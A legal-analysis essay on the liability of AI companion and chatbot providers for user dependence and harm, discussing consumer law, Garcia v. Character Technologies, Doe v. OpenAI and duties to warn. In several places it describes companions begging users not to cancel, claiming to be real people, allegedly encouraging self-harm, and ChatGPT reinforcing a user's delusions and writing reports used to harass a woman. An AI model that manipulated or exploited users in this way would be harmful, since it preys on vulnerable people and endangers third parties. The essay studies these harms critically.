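The general test of fairness also applies to terms that don't concern injury. It asks whether a term creates a significant imbalance contrary to good faith. Rauh and colleagues found that Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky claimed the right to change their terms immediately and without notice. The EU's list of suspect terms includes those that let a company change a contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. Judges in the EU and Britain must consider fairness even when the consumer has not raised it, which helps people who cannot afford a lawyer. But striking out a term only removes a defence, so Mara would still need to show that the provider had broken a duty.

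### Selling to people who are lonely

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how a company sells, regardless of its contract terms. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the decisions of an average consumer, meaning someone who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful.

The directive changes the test for vulnerable groups. Courts judge a practice by its effect on an average member of a clearly identifiable group if the trader could reasonably foresee that it would distort only that group's decisions, because of their mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Loneliness is not on the list, though the European Commission interprets vulnerability more broadly in its guidance. Foreseeability should be the easier part to prove. Replika gives new users a long mental health survey that asks about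 depression, so it can expect some of them to be depressed.

The directive applies to decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product. The Commission's guidance also includes decisions to keep using a service, which would cover Mara's five hours a day, but the guidance does not bind courts.

One way a companion app could break these rules is by misleading users. Rauh and colleagues found apps claiming "infinite" memory, and Paradot promised paying users a "smarter, more emotionally aware" companion. The second claim is vague enough that most buyers would treat it as ordinary sales talk, but a lonely person deciding whether to pay might take it seriously.

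The app's conduct could also count as an aggressive practice, which includes using a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Under the directive, courts must consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune it knew about and whether it put disproportionate barriers in the way of a consumer who wanted to end the contract. Replika shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription screen and has it respond warmly when the user buys things for it, but most shops also use friendly staff to encourage sales. The case would be much stronger if Mara had told the companion that her father had just died and it had begged her not to cancel because she would then have nobody. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or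 an end to the contract.

American federal law has a comparable test. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, thinks the FTC could use section 5 against AI tools that mislead or emotionally exploit users. Under the FTC's own 1980 policy, however, emotional harm is ordinarily not enough to count as substantial injury, though lost wages or damage to health would be. The provider would add that Mara could have avoided the injury by closing the app, a good argument for her first week of use that is weaker by her fourth month.

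Deception may be simpler to prove. When a company aims ads at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the ads. Mara cannot sue under the FTC Act herself, but many state consumer laws would let her.

### Contracts that dependence can undo

Three doctrines might make a dependent adult's contract voidable because of how it came about, and all of them assume a human persuader.

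One relevant doctrine is undue influence. In California's civil code, it includes using someone's confidence to gain an unfair advantage over them, or taking unfair advantage of their weakness of mind or distress. In England, someone who placed trust and confidence in the other side, and then made a deal that calls for an explanation, can shift the burden of proof to the other side, which must then show that the person agreed freely.

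Timing is a problem for Mara because she bought her subscription before she met the companion, so attachment can't explain that purchase. It could explain renewals and extras, which she would buy after months of confiding in the companion. Even then, $120 a year is an ordinary price that needs no explanation. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a man whose wife discovered that he had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend, and a court might well want an explanation for that.

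The provider could argue that Mara trusts the companion and not the company, but this is a poor defence. Lange compares the arrangement to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls for words that Cyrano supplies and Christian speaks. The comparison describes the user's position well, but a company that controls the software and earns money from it should not be in a better legal position than one that sends a human salesman.

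To decide whether contract terms are unconscionable, a Californian court asks whether one side imposed or hid them and whether they are unreasonably one-sided. The more one-sided the terms are, the less the court needs to find that they were imposed or hidden, and vice versa. The court can then strike out a single clause and leave the rest of the contract in place. Unconscionability is a better argument against the clause on user safety than against the subscription, since Mara paid a normal price for something she wanted.

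Australian courts use unconscionability more broadly, and one of their cases is close to this subject. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), a solicitor was infatuated with a woman who did not return his feelings. She told him that she faced eviction and would kill herself if it happened, so he bought her a house. She had largely invented the threat of eviction. The High Court held that she had exploited his emotional dependence and made her give up the house. He was a capable adult with legal training, so a court can undo a transaction because of dependence even when the dependent person has full capacity. But the court relied on her deliberate deceit, and a provider whose model produced similar pleas without anyone intending it would argue that it had deceived nobody.

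Japan has the most specific rule. Since 2019, its Consumer Contract Act has let consumers cancel contracts made through "date selling", in which a salesperson feigns romantic interest. The consumer must lack social experience, have romantic or similar feelings for the salesperson, and wrongly believe they are mutual. The salesperson must know this and exploit it by saying the relationship will end unless the consumer signs. The right to cancel expires one year after the consumer is free to use it or five years after the contract is made, whichever comes first.

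A companion could easily produce the forbidden threat. "If you don't renew, you'll lose me" is close to what the rule describes, whereas "Your subscription ends on Friday" only states a fact about billing. The other elements fit less well. The Act refers to a person who solicits the contract, and a court would have to decide whether software can count as one. Mara knows that the companion is software, so she may not believe that it loves her. Her brother would struggle to show that a woman of 34 lacks social experience, although age alone does not decide this. A user who sincerely believed that the companion returned his love would have the best claim, but he might also be the least likely to bring it.

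The requirement of knowledge is harder still. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated currency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software. That works for software that follows fixed rules, but nobody at Mara's provider wrote the sentence about losing her companion or knew that it would appear. A court could instead ask what the company knew about its model in general, such as whether its own tests had produced pleas like this one before people bought the service. That seems the better approach, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by not testing its model.

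### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Product liability avoids most of these problems. It makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness, and the injured person does not need a contract with the manufacturer. The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

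Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. According to her complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months of downloading the app, quit his basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of its characters. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

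The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 she let most of it continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so she did not rule on whether the app had caused his death.

Conway's central ruling was that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. American courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products, so a novelist is not strictly liable for a reader's emotional distress. The app's alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of ways to report problems, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

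For Mara, the lack of a tool for limiting her hours would probably count as a design choice, while a single cruel remark from the companion would not. A habit of pleading with users who try to leave is harder to classify. Like the remark, it consists of words, but the company's training and testing influence how often they appear.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words produced by a language model express anything.

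In her negligence claim, Garcia argued that the company owed her son a duty because it controlled the app, much as a hospital owes a duty to a patient in its custody. Conway found no authority for that argument, but she accepted a wider ground in Florida law, that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. This is important for dependent users because the duty requires neither a contract nor a special relationship.

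Claims for failure to warn and for unfair trade practices also survived. The unfair trade practices claim rested on characters that insisted they were real people, and on the allegation that Sewell believed them. Mara would find both claims difficult because she knows the companion is software, and under Florida law a user who already knows the risks cannot blame the lack of a warning. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did not dismiss the claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had aided the company, and she postponed deciding whether her court had jurisdiction over the founders.

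Garcia's case settled before a jury heard the evidence. Figueroa notes from the court file that the parties reported a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, about fifteen months after Garcia sued. That July, Character.AI told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had reached a "comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' lawsuits over alleged injuries to minors (*Social media on steroids*, 2026). Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) reports that courts dismissed the settled cases in October and that no court had by then found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

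The ruling therefore has less force than its fame suggests. It binds no other court, and it leaves open whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death, and whether an adult could bring the same claim. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early wins might give false hope, though he also thought lawsuits might destroy the AI industry. Neither had happened by late 2026. But Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have refused to apply Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post, to chatbot companies. If that holds, chatbot companies will lack a defence that social media companies had.

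A user with a valid claim can also recover only what the provider is able to pay. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported in October that Character.AI had gone bankrupt. Its case is under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Private lawsuits against the company are usually halted, and anyone with an unsettled claim joins its other creditors.

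The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make product liability claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly covers software and medically recognised harm to psychological health. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. A dependent user would still need a diagnosis and proof that a defect caused the illness.

### Does cultivating attachment create a duty?

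Lange makes a moral argument that could support a broader legal one. If a financial adviser spends months winning a client's trust, and he confides in her about his fears and his family and comes to rely on her, she cannot excuse herself by saying that she promised nothing and he chose to trust her. If she was following her firm's script, the firm also has obligations, because it designed the method and profits from it.

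On this view, a companion provider is in the firm's position. It builds in the warmth and memory, knows that people will rely on them, and earns money when they do. Lange thinks the provider's obligations are stronger because it has helped to create the user's vulnerability, whereas a doctor's patients are usually ill already.

The provider does not have to keep Mara's companion running forever. Lange asks that it not design the companion to make promises it will not keep, that it keep commercial interests out of its decisions to alter the companion, and that it warn users before an update changes a personality they know. Makers of general assistants have a weaker version of these duties. If they can foresee that people will use the product as a companion, they should either discourage that use or accept the consequences.

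Companies usually reply that they told users what the product is. The ABA Journal describes a case in which a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation over false output and lost, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. That warning was useful because a reader who knows a statement may be false can check it. A notice that the companion is an AI helps Mara much less, because she already knew that and became attached anyway. Lange argues that a disclosure in the terms is part of the sale and cannot cancel expectations created by the conversations.

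A critic might reply that I would be too quick to move from there to a general legal duty of care, because it would treat adults as patients. Therapists owe demanding duties partly because they assess the people they treat, with their consent. A provider with similar duties would have to monitor Mara's mood, judge whether the companion was good for her, and perhaps limit her use of it against her will. Many users would lose something they value. Lange cites a study in which users of companion chatbots reported benefits to their social lives, while non-users expected harm.

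This objection counts against a duty to treat users, but not against a duty to stop exploiting them. The provider can stop its companion from begging customers to renew without diagnosing anyone, and the rule could be the same for every adult. Ordinary consumer law already comes close to requiring this. A duty to notice that a particular user is getting worse and to respond is much more intrusive, and Lange's argument does not establish it.

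Providers cannot plausibly claim that dependence is unforeseeable. Meetali Jain, the lawyer who brought Garcia's case, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they blamed on chatbots, including emotional dependency. About 80% were men. These reports show that companies have had plenty of warning about the problem, but not how common it is, because people who contact a lawyer who sues AI companies are a heavily selected group.

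### What regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority acted first, ordering Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023. It cited risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In May 2025 it announced that it had fined Luka €5 million. Luka had failed to identify a proper legal basis for using people's data, its privacy notice was inadequate, and it had no effective age checks. Italian law let the company challenge the fine in court.

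The authority worried about vulnerable users but punished data protection failures, probably because those were easier to prove. Rauh and colleagues found similar problems in other apps. Linky and Nomi, for example, had clauses stating that they could use data for "any purpose". A fine for such a clause may make a company more careful without changing how its companion behaves.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry and ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The companies must answer, but the FTC did not accuse any of them of breaking the law by issuing the orders, and it has no deadline for finishing this type of study. The answers could still be valuable because they would show what each company knew about dependence and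 when.

American states have gone further by suing AI companies. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general, a fuller version of which became public in October 2026. The complaint alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves in 2025 conversations, some with children. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company had added safeguards by then. Florida has sued OpenAI, and Moen lists further state suits against OpenAI from 14 October 2026. All of these claims are still allegations. Bankruptcy generally does not stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, so Kentucky may be able to seek an order changing how Character.AI operates even if it never collects a penalty.

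## How a relative's or victim's warning affects the duty of care

Until Mara's brother emails her provider, it can plausibly claim that it knew nothing specific about her. Once he has emailed, it can no longer claim this, even though he has no right to have the account closed. His warning matters mainly in negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Suing in negligence doesn't require a contract with the provider, so someone a user has threatened may also be able to sue.

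### The four parts of a negligence claim

A person who sues a provider for negligence must prove four things:

1. The provider owed her a duty of care.
2. It breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable provider would have done.
3. The breach caused her harm.
4. The harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

A warning helps a claimant prove duty and breach, because courts consider whether the provider could foresee harm when they decide both whether it owed a duty and how much care was reasonable. The claimant can also point to something specific that the provider could have done. Mara's lawyer can ask why nobody looked at her account on the day the warning email arrived, rather than having to argue that the provider should have picked her out from a million other users.

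The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose reviewing an account costs $50 and might prevent a $1 million injury. For an ordinary account, if the chance of preventing the injury is one in a million, the review is worth $1 and the provider can skip it. If a credible warning raises the chance to one in a thousand, the review is worth $1,000. These figures are invented, and courts rarely have real ones, but they show why a provider may reasonably leave a million accounts unread and still be careless if it fails to review one it was credibly warned about.

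A warning alone can't create a duty of care. A passer-by who hears that a stranger is in danger usually has no duty to help, because the common law rarely requires people to rescue others from dangers they did not create. California's Supreme Court applied this principle in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about athletes whose coach had abused them. A defendant generally has no duty to protect someone from a third person unless it helped create the danger or had a special relationship with either of them.

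The effect of a warning depends on what the AI was doing. If Mara's companion had encouraged her to hurt herself, the provider's product would have added to the danger. If she had raised the subject and the companion had told her to call a crisis line, the danger would have come from elsewhere. Her lawyer would then have to make the harder argument that months of paid, intimate conversation had created a special relationship.

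### *Doe v. OpenAI*

A woman suing under the name Jane Doe alleges that she warned OpenAI about a dangerous user and that it did nothing. Her law firm, Edelson PC, filed the *Complaint* (2026) in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. Doe had not seen the user's chats and relied on documents he had sent her, his descriptions of the chats, and emails to OpenAI that he had copied to her.

The user is her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. According to Doe, months of heavy use of GPT-4o convinced him that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. In July 2025 she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also had it write dozens of reports on her in clinical language, one of which gave him 96% for integrity and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

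On about 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him that it was deactivating his account for activity it categorised as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day and said it would consider no further appeals. The next day it restored his access, apologised and told him that it had deactivated the account by mistake. Doe alleges that an automated system made the first decision and that a member of staff reversed it.

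There may have been an innocent reason for the reversal, though it looks bad in hindsight. The man was producing large numbers of files about breathing and asphyxiation, which an automated system could have mistaken for work on a weapon. Doe's lawyers allege that the reviewer had access to chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But they know the titles from a screenshot that the user sent about four weeks after the reversal, so the chats may not have existed in August. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who read the court exhibits, guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* that the second title refers to a theory about sleep apnoea in pregnancy rather than a plan for violence.

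Within days, OpenAI had a clearer chance to notice Doe. The user complained to its Trust and Safety team that his paid subscription was still missing, and he linked to a report that gave her full name. The team advised him to check that he was signed in to the right account. He replied that this was a matter of life or death and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them. OpenAI then restored his subscription.

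On 13 November 2025, Doe herself wrote to OpenAI's support and Trust and Safety addresses. She gave the user's name and email address, described him as her ex-boyfriend and stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT to harass her, and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. The next day someone from support replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more.

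Doe alleges that over the following weeks he left her threatening voicemails, used ChatGPT to encode a death threat in Base64, and sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April a judge ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail.

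Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe's lawyers say it offered to suspend the account on 9 April, and Doe had described the situation to OpenAI in November. Whichever date is right, her own email had no visible result in almost five months, while her lawyers' message got one in about a day. The alleged stalker's arrest and release may have made the risk look more serious by then, but people without lawyers will probably conclude that OpenAI responds faster to lawyers than to them.

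### What the court ordered

A temporary restraining order is a short-term emergency order that a court can make before it hears the full case. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) contains five requests. Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on 13 April and granted part of it.

| What Doe asked for | What the judge reportedly ordered |
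|---|---|
| Keep the user off ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products | His accounts stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May |
| Make sure he has not opened new accounts | No order reported, though OpenAI had offered to take some steps |
| Tell Doe if he tries to get back in | No order reported |
| Warn other potential victims and the police of any threat | No order reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and account records and give them to Doe | OpenAI must give the chat logs to her lawyers by 17 April |

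The suspension mostly held OpenAI to a step it had already taken, though OpenAI could no longer change its mind as it had in August. The chat logs were probably more useful to Doe, because she could learn from them whether he was planning to harm her, and her lawyers could learn what OpenAI would have seen if it had investigated in November.

The order did not establish that OpenAI owed Doe a duty. A California judge deciding such an application considers how likely the claimant is to win at trial and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Doe said she feared for her life, while OpenAI stood to lose one customer whom it had already suspended, so she could get the order even with a fairly uncertain legal claim. It is unclear whether the court extended the suspension on 6 May or how far the case has progressed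 since.

### The blocked user's free speech

At the hearing, OpenAI argued that a court-ordered ban might violate the user's First Amendment rights. Volokh, whose research assistant listened in, reports that OpenAI relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law barring registered sex offenders from social media. OpenAI argued that an order banning someone from ChatGPT entirely also stops him from looking up harmless information, and so restricts far more speech than necessary.

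Volokh shares the concern. OpenAI is a private company and can cut off a user without raising any First Amendment problem, but a court that orders it to do so uses state power. The user was not a party to Doe's case, so nobody represented him when the judge decided. In an earlier Volokh Conspiracy post, *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, Volokh noted that Doe's lawyers had not discussed the user's speech. They claimed in their application that the order would impose no burden, which may be true for OpenAI but ignores the user, who would lose his account.

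Courts already issue orders like Kahn's to protect people from stalkers. A California judge can order an alleged stalker to stay away from someone before hearing from him, because warning him might provoke the violence the order is meant to prevent. The order is short, and he can contest it at a hearing a few weeks later. Kahn's order applied to one man because of recent threats and lasted 23 days, whereas the law in *Packingham* applied to a whole class of people, many of whom had finished their sentences. Doe had also obtained an emergency protective order against the man. Volokh himself accepts that an emergency ban of this kind might be justifiable.

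This answer justifies a three-week ban much better than a permanent one. An alleged stalker facing a restraining order becomes a party to the case and can defend himself, but Doe's ex-boyfriend had only OpenAI to raise his rights. A company is not a reliable advocate for a user when it stands to lose only one subscription and wants to end a lawsuit. The ex-boyfriend had also been found incompetent, so a letter inviting him to attend might not have been enough. A court considering a long ban should notify the user and, if he cannot represent himself, appoint someone who can.

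A narrower order requiring OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from writing about Doe might also have worked, and would have left the man free to ask about anything else. But he could have evaded it by giving her another name, so the case for a complete ban was stronger while the danger seemed immediate.

### When a company promises to act

OpenAI's reply to Doe raises a separate issue, because a company that agrees to help may take on a new duty. An English gambling case, *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), shows how such a duty can arise and why the claimant can still lose.

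In 2006 Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer and compulsive gambler, asked the bookmaker William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. Its staff agreed, but the company did not impose the bar, and he went on to lose about £2 million. The High Court held that William Hill had no general duty to save problem gamblers from their own bets. But by agreeing to his request, it had accepted a specific duty to keep him out of telephone betting, which it then breached.

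Calvert still recovered nothing. The judge found that if William Hill had kept its promise, Calvert would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers, though perhaps more slowly. The Court of Appeal agreed. Because of William Hill's carelessness, Calvert lost his money there rather than elsewhere, but he could not prove that he ended up poorer as a result.

Doe has a weaker promise than Calvert had. The opening of her complaint quotes OpenAI as promising "appropriate action", but the fuller account of the email mentions only that OpenAI was carefully reviewing her information. A promise to review her report does not commit OpenAI to banning anyone, but it might still support a duty to carry out the review with reasonable care, especially if Doe waited for the result before taking other steps to protect herself. Her lawyers also cite a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI told the Canadian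 government that it would improve how it refers dangerous users to the police. She can hardly have relied on that letter, because OpenAI wrote it to someone else three months after her warning.

A US federal appeals court considered a similar promise in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). A woman's ex-boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive allegedly told her that the company would take them down, but it did not do so for some time. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim, but it allowed her to pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise she relied on. If courts continue to refuse Section 230 protection to chatbot companies, Doe, unlike Barnes, can pursue both kinds of claim.

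Causation may be Doe's biggest problem. OpenAI's failure to act on her email can only have caused harm after 13 November, and she says the harassment had already gone on for seven months by then. The man didn't need AI to leave a voicemail or to encode text in Base64, which free websites can do. OpenAI could argue, as William Hill did, that he would have carried on using another company's product.

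She has a better argument about the reports, because he would have struggled to write dozens of long, official-looking documents without a chatbot, and another chatbot might have refused to score her character. She also alleges that ChatGPT strengthened the delusions behind the threats, and that OpenAI's apology to him in August strengthened them further. If she can prove that, the harm since August counts too. California's test is whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so she need not show that it was the only cause.

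### The dispute over a duty to warn

Doe wanted OpenAI to block the user and to warn her and other people about him. OpenAI denies having any general duty of this kind, and two groups of lawsuits over mass killings will test its position.

One group of lawsuits concerns an attack at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died and six were wounded. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, had sued OpenAI. Prosecutors say ChatGPT gave the accused man advice he used to plan the attack. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

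OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the Florida suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the widow's answer to OpenAI's First Amendment defence. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

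The other group of suits concerns a February 2026 attack at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. On 7 December, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss those suits too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes OpenAI as denying that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

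A therapist's duty to protect third parties comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. Nobody had warned her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The state's legislature later limited the duty to cases where a patient has made a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

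OpenAI has a fair point about the comparison with therapists. A therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge risk. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write crime fiction, make bad jokes or describe violent thoughts they will never act on. If it had to warn someone about each of these users, the police would receive a huge number of useless reports, and people would stop confiding in chatbots even when it helped them.

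The comparison becomes less unfair once the company has singled someone out. Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI offered those numbers as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. They could also support an argument that OpenAI's systems had repeatedly detected a problem, though automated refusals do not prove that any employee knew.

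A ruling for OpenAI in Florida would not necessarily defeat a claim like Doe's. If the court accepts that OpenAI could not have known about the plan, Doe can reply that she gave OpenAI a name, an email address and a description of what was happening. She would have more trouble if the court held that an AI company never has to warn a victim, whatever it knows. She could still argue that OpenAI was careless to restore the man's access. Her lawyers call this negligent entrustment, a claim people more often bring against someone who lent a car to a drunk driver.

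### A victim and a worried relative

Doe asked OpenAI for a ban because she was afraid of the user, whereas Mara's brother asks for one because he is worried about Mara. The provider may owe them different duties.

Doe claims that OpenAI owed her a duty because its user was likely to harm her, so she doesn't need to show that a ban would have been good for him. Any duty that arises from the brother's email is owed to Mara. The provider has to consider what is reasonably likely to keep her safe, not what would give her brother peace of mind. If closing the account would make her worse, that duty is a reason to leave it open.

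The difference also affects the remedy. A victim may reasonably ask a court to block the user and to let her lawyers see what he has written about her, because his interest in privacy is weaker when he is using the account to threaten her. Mara has threatened nobody. Her brother's fear for her does not justify giving him her chats, and a ban meant to protect her would take away her own account.

Doe can sue because she says that OpenAI's carelessness injured her. If the provider ignored the brother's email and Mara came to harm, the claim would be hers. If she died, whether he could sue would depend on local law. In California, a brother generally cannot bring a claim for wrongful death if his sister leaves a child or a living parent. Courts also seldom compensate relatives for grief alone. The brother may therefore have no claim of his own, even though he gave the warning and may have the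 only copy of it. His email would still be valuable evidence for anyone who did have a claim.

Someone who is worried about a user can later become that user's victim. In July 2025, when Doe urged her ex-boyfriend to get help, she was in much the same position as Mara's brother. If she had written to OpenAI then, it could reasonably have checked on him and left his account open. By November he was sending reports about her to her employers and friends. A provider should therefore ask a requester whether the user has threatened them, and review the case if the answer changes.

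### Does liability reward companies for not reading complaints?

If a warning makes a provider easier to sue, its lawyers might prefer that nobody read the warnings. Once the company reads the email from Mara's brother, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the risk, and it may later have to explain that risk in court.

Negligence law mostly avoids this problem because it covers what the provider should have known as well as what it did know. A message usually counts as notice when it reaches an address the company has published for that purpose, even if nobody opens it. Reading complaints is also a small burden compared with the harm that some of them describe, so under Hand's test a large provider that left them unread would probably be careless for that reason alone.

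The worry is more justified when a claim depends on what the company actually knew. Doe is asking for punitive damages. To get them in California, she would have to prove something close to conscious disregard of her safety, which is harder to prove against a company that never read her email. A court could treat deliberate ignorance as disregard, but she would need evidence that it was deliberate.

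A provider might also make warnings hard to send by offering only a chatbot for support, or a form that requires signing in to the user's account. The design defects alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included a lack of ways to report problems, so a provider that removed its complaints address to avoid being put on notice might give claimants another argument.

Providers could also overreact by suspending every user whom a relative reports. Courts can discourage this by judging how a provider investigated rather than whether it did what the requester asked. A provider that read the email, looked for signs of danger, asked Mara how she was and recorded why it left her account open would have a good defence, even if its decision turned out to be wrong. A provider that closed her account without asking her anything would have little evidence that it had acted carefully.

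Somebody read Doe's complaint, but she alleges that OpenAI failed to connect it with a ban it had imposed and lifted eleven weeks earlier, or with the user's strange emails to its safety team. If that is true, a rule that only required companies to read complaints would not have helped her. The person who reads a warning needs to see the account's earlier safety flags and have the authority to act on them.

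### If Mara's brother reports a threat of self-harm

Suppose Mara's brother writes to the provider on a Friday evening and asks it to close her account at once. He gives the email address she uses for the app and says she told him the night before that she would end her life if anyone took the companion away.

The provider now knows of a specific danger to an identifiable user, and knows that closing her account, as her brother asks, might bring it about. His email therefore makes harm foreseeable both from ignoring the threat and from closing the account. A careful provider would have a trained person read the email that evening and check the account for signs that the threat was real. That person might have to open recent chats, an intrusion that is much easier to justify for a threat to her life than for a complaint about her hours.

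Her lawyer could reasonably argue that the provider owed her a duty. She is a paying customer, the provider's software talks to her every day, and the provider can change what the software writes. The argument would be stronger if the chats showed the companion encouraging her or telling her that her family did not care, and weaker if it had repeatedly urged her to get help. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, is making a related claim. Tech Observer reports that he sued OpenAI in San Francisco in May 2026, alleging that it did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025.

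Causation would depend heavily on timing. If Mara hurt herself at seven that evening, an hour after the email, even a well-run provider might not have reached her. If she hurt herself ten days later and nobody had read the email, her lawyer could argue that a message, a change in the companion's replies or a call to the emergency services might have helped in that time. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had custody of the person or a special relationship that included preventing suicide. English courts are more willing to hold a defendant responsible if the purpose of the duty was to prevent self-harm.

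The defence that worked for William Hill would be less useful here. If the complaint were that the provider had failed to close the account, the provider could answer that Mara would have opened another elsewhere. But the existence of other companion apps would be irrelevant to a complaint that nobody checked on her or called for help.

The provider should also be careful what it tells the brother. If a support agent writes "We'll check on her tonight", the brother may decide not to drive to her flat, and the provider may have taken on a duty it would not otherwise have had. The agent should promise only what the staff on shift will do, and should tell him to call the emergency services himself without waiting for an answer.

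## Choosing between contact, limits, suspension and closure

A provider that takes the brother's email seriously still has to decide what to do about Mara's account. He asked for closure, but the provider could instead use one or several of six milder measures.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can achieve | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting the user | A private channel and someone to read the reply | Her own account of what is happening | She ignores it, or writes that she is fine when she isn't |
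| Offering help | Services that exist where she lives | A first conversation with a person who can help | It reads like a standard notice, and she feels accused |
| Changing how the AI responds | Control over the model's behaviour towards one user | Less pleading and less pressure to stay | She experiences the change as rejection |
| Time limits | A count of her use on every device | More sleep, and time for other people | She spends the other hours on a different app |
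| Alerting a chosen person | Someone she named in advance | A visit or a phone call | She named nobody, or the wrong person |
| Suspension | A specific reason and an end date | A break in which she can see how she manages without it | She only waits for it to end, or has no support on a bad night |
| Closure | Her request, someone's legal authority, or a power in the terms | A definite end | She starts again elsewhere |

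The order is approximate. A woman who has hidden an AI boyfriend from her family might prefer a week's suspension to a text message asking her mother to check on her, even if she once named her mother as her contact.

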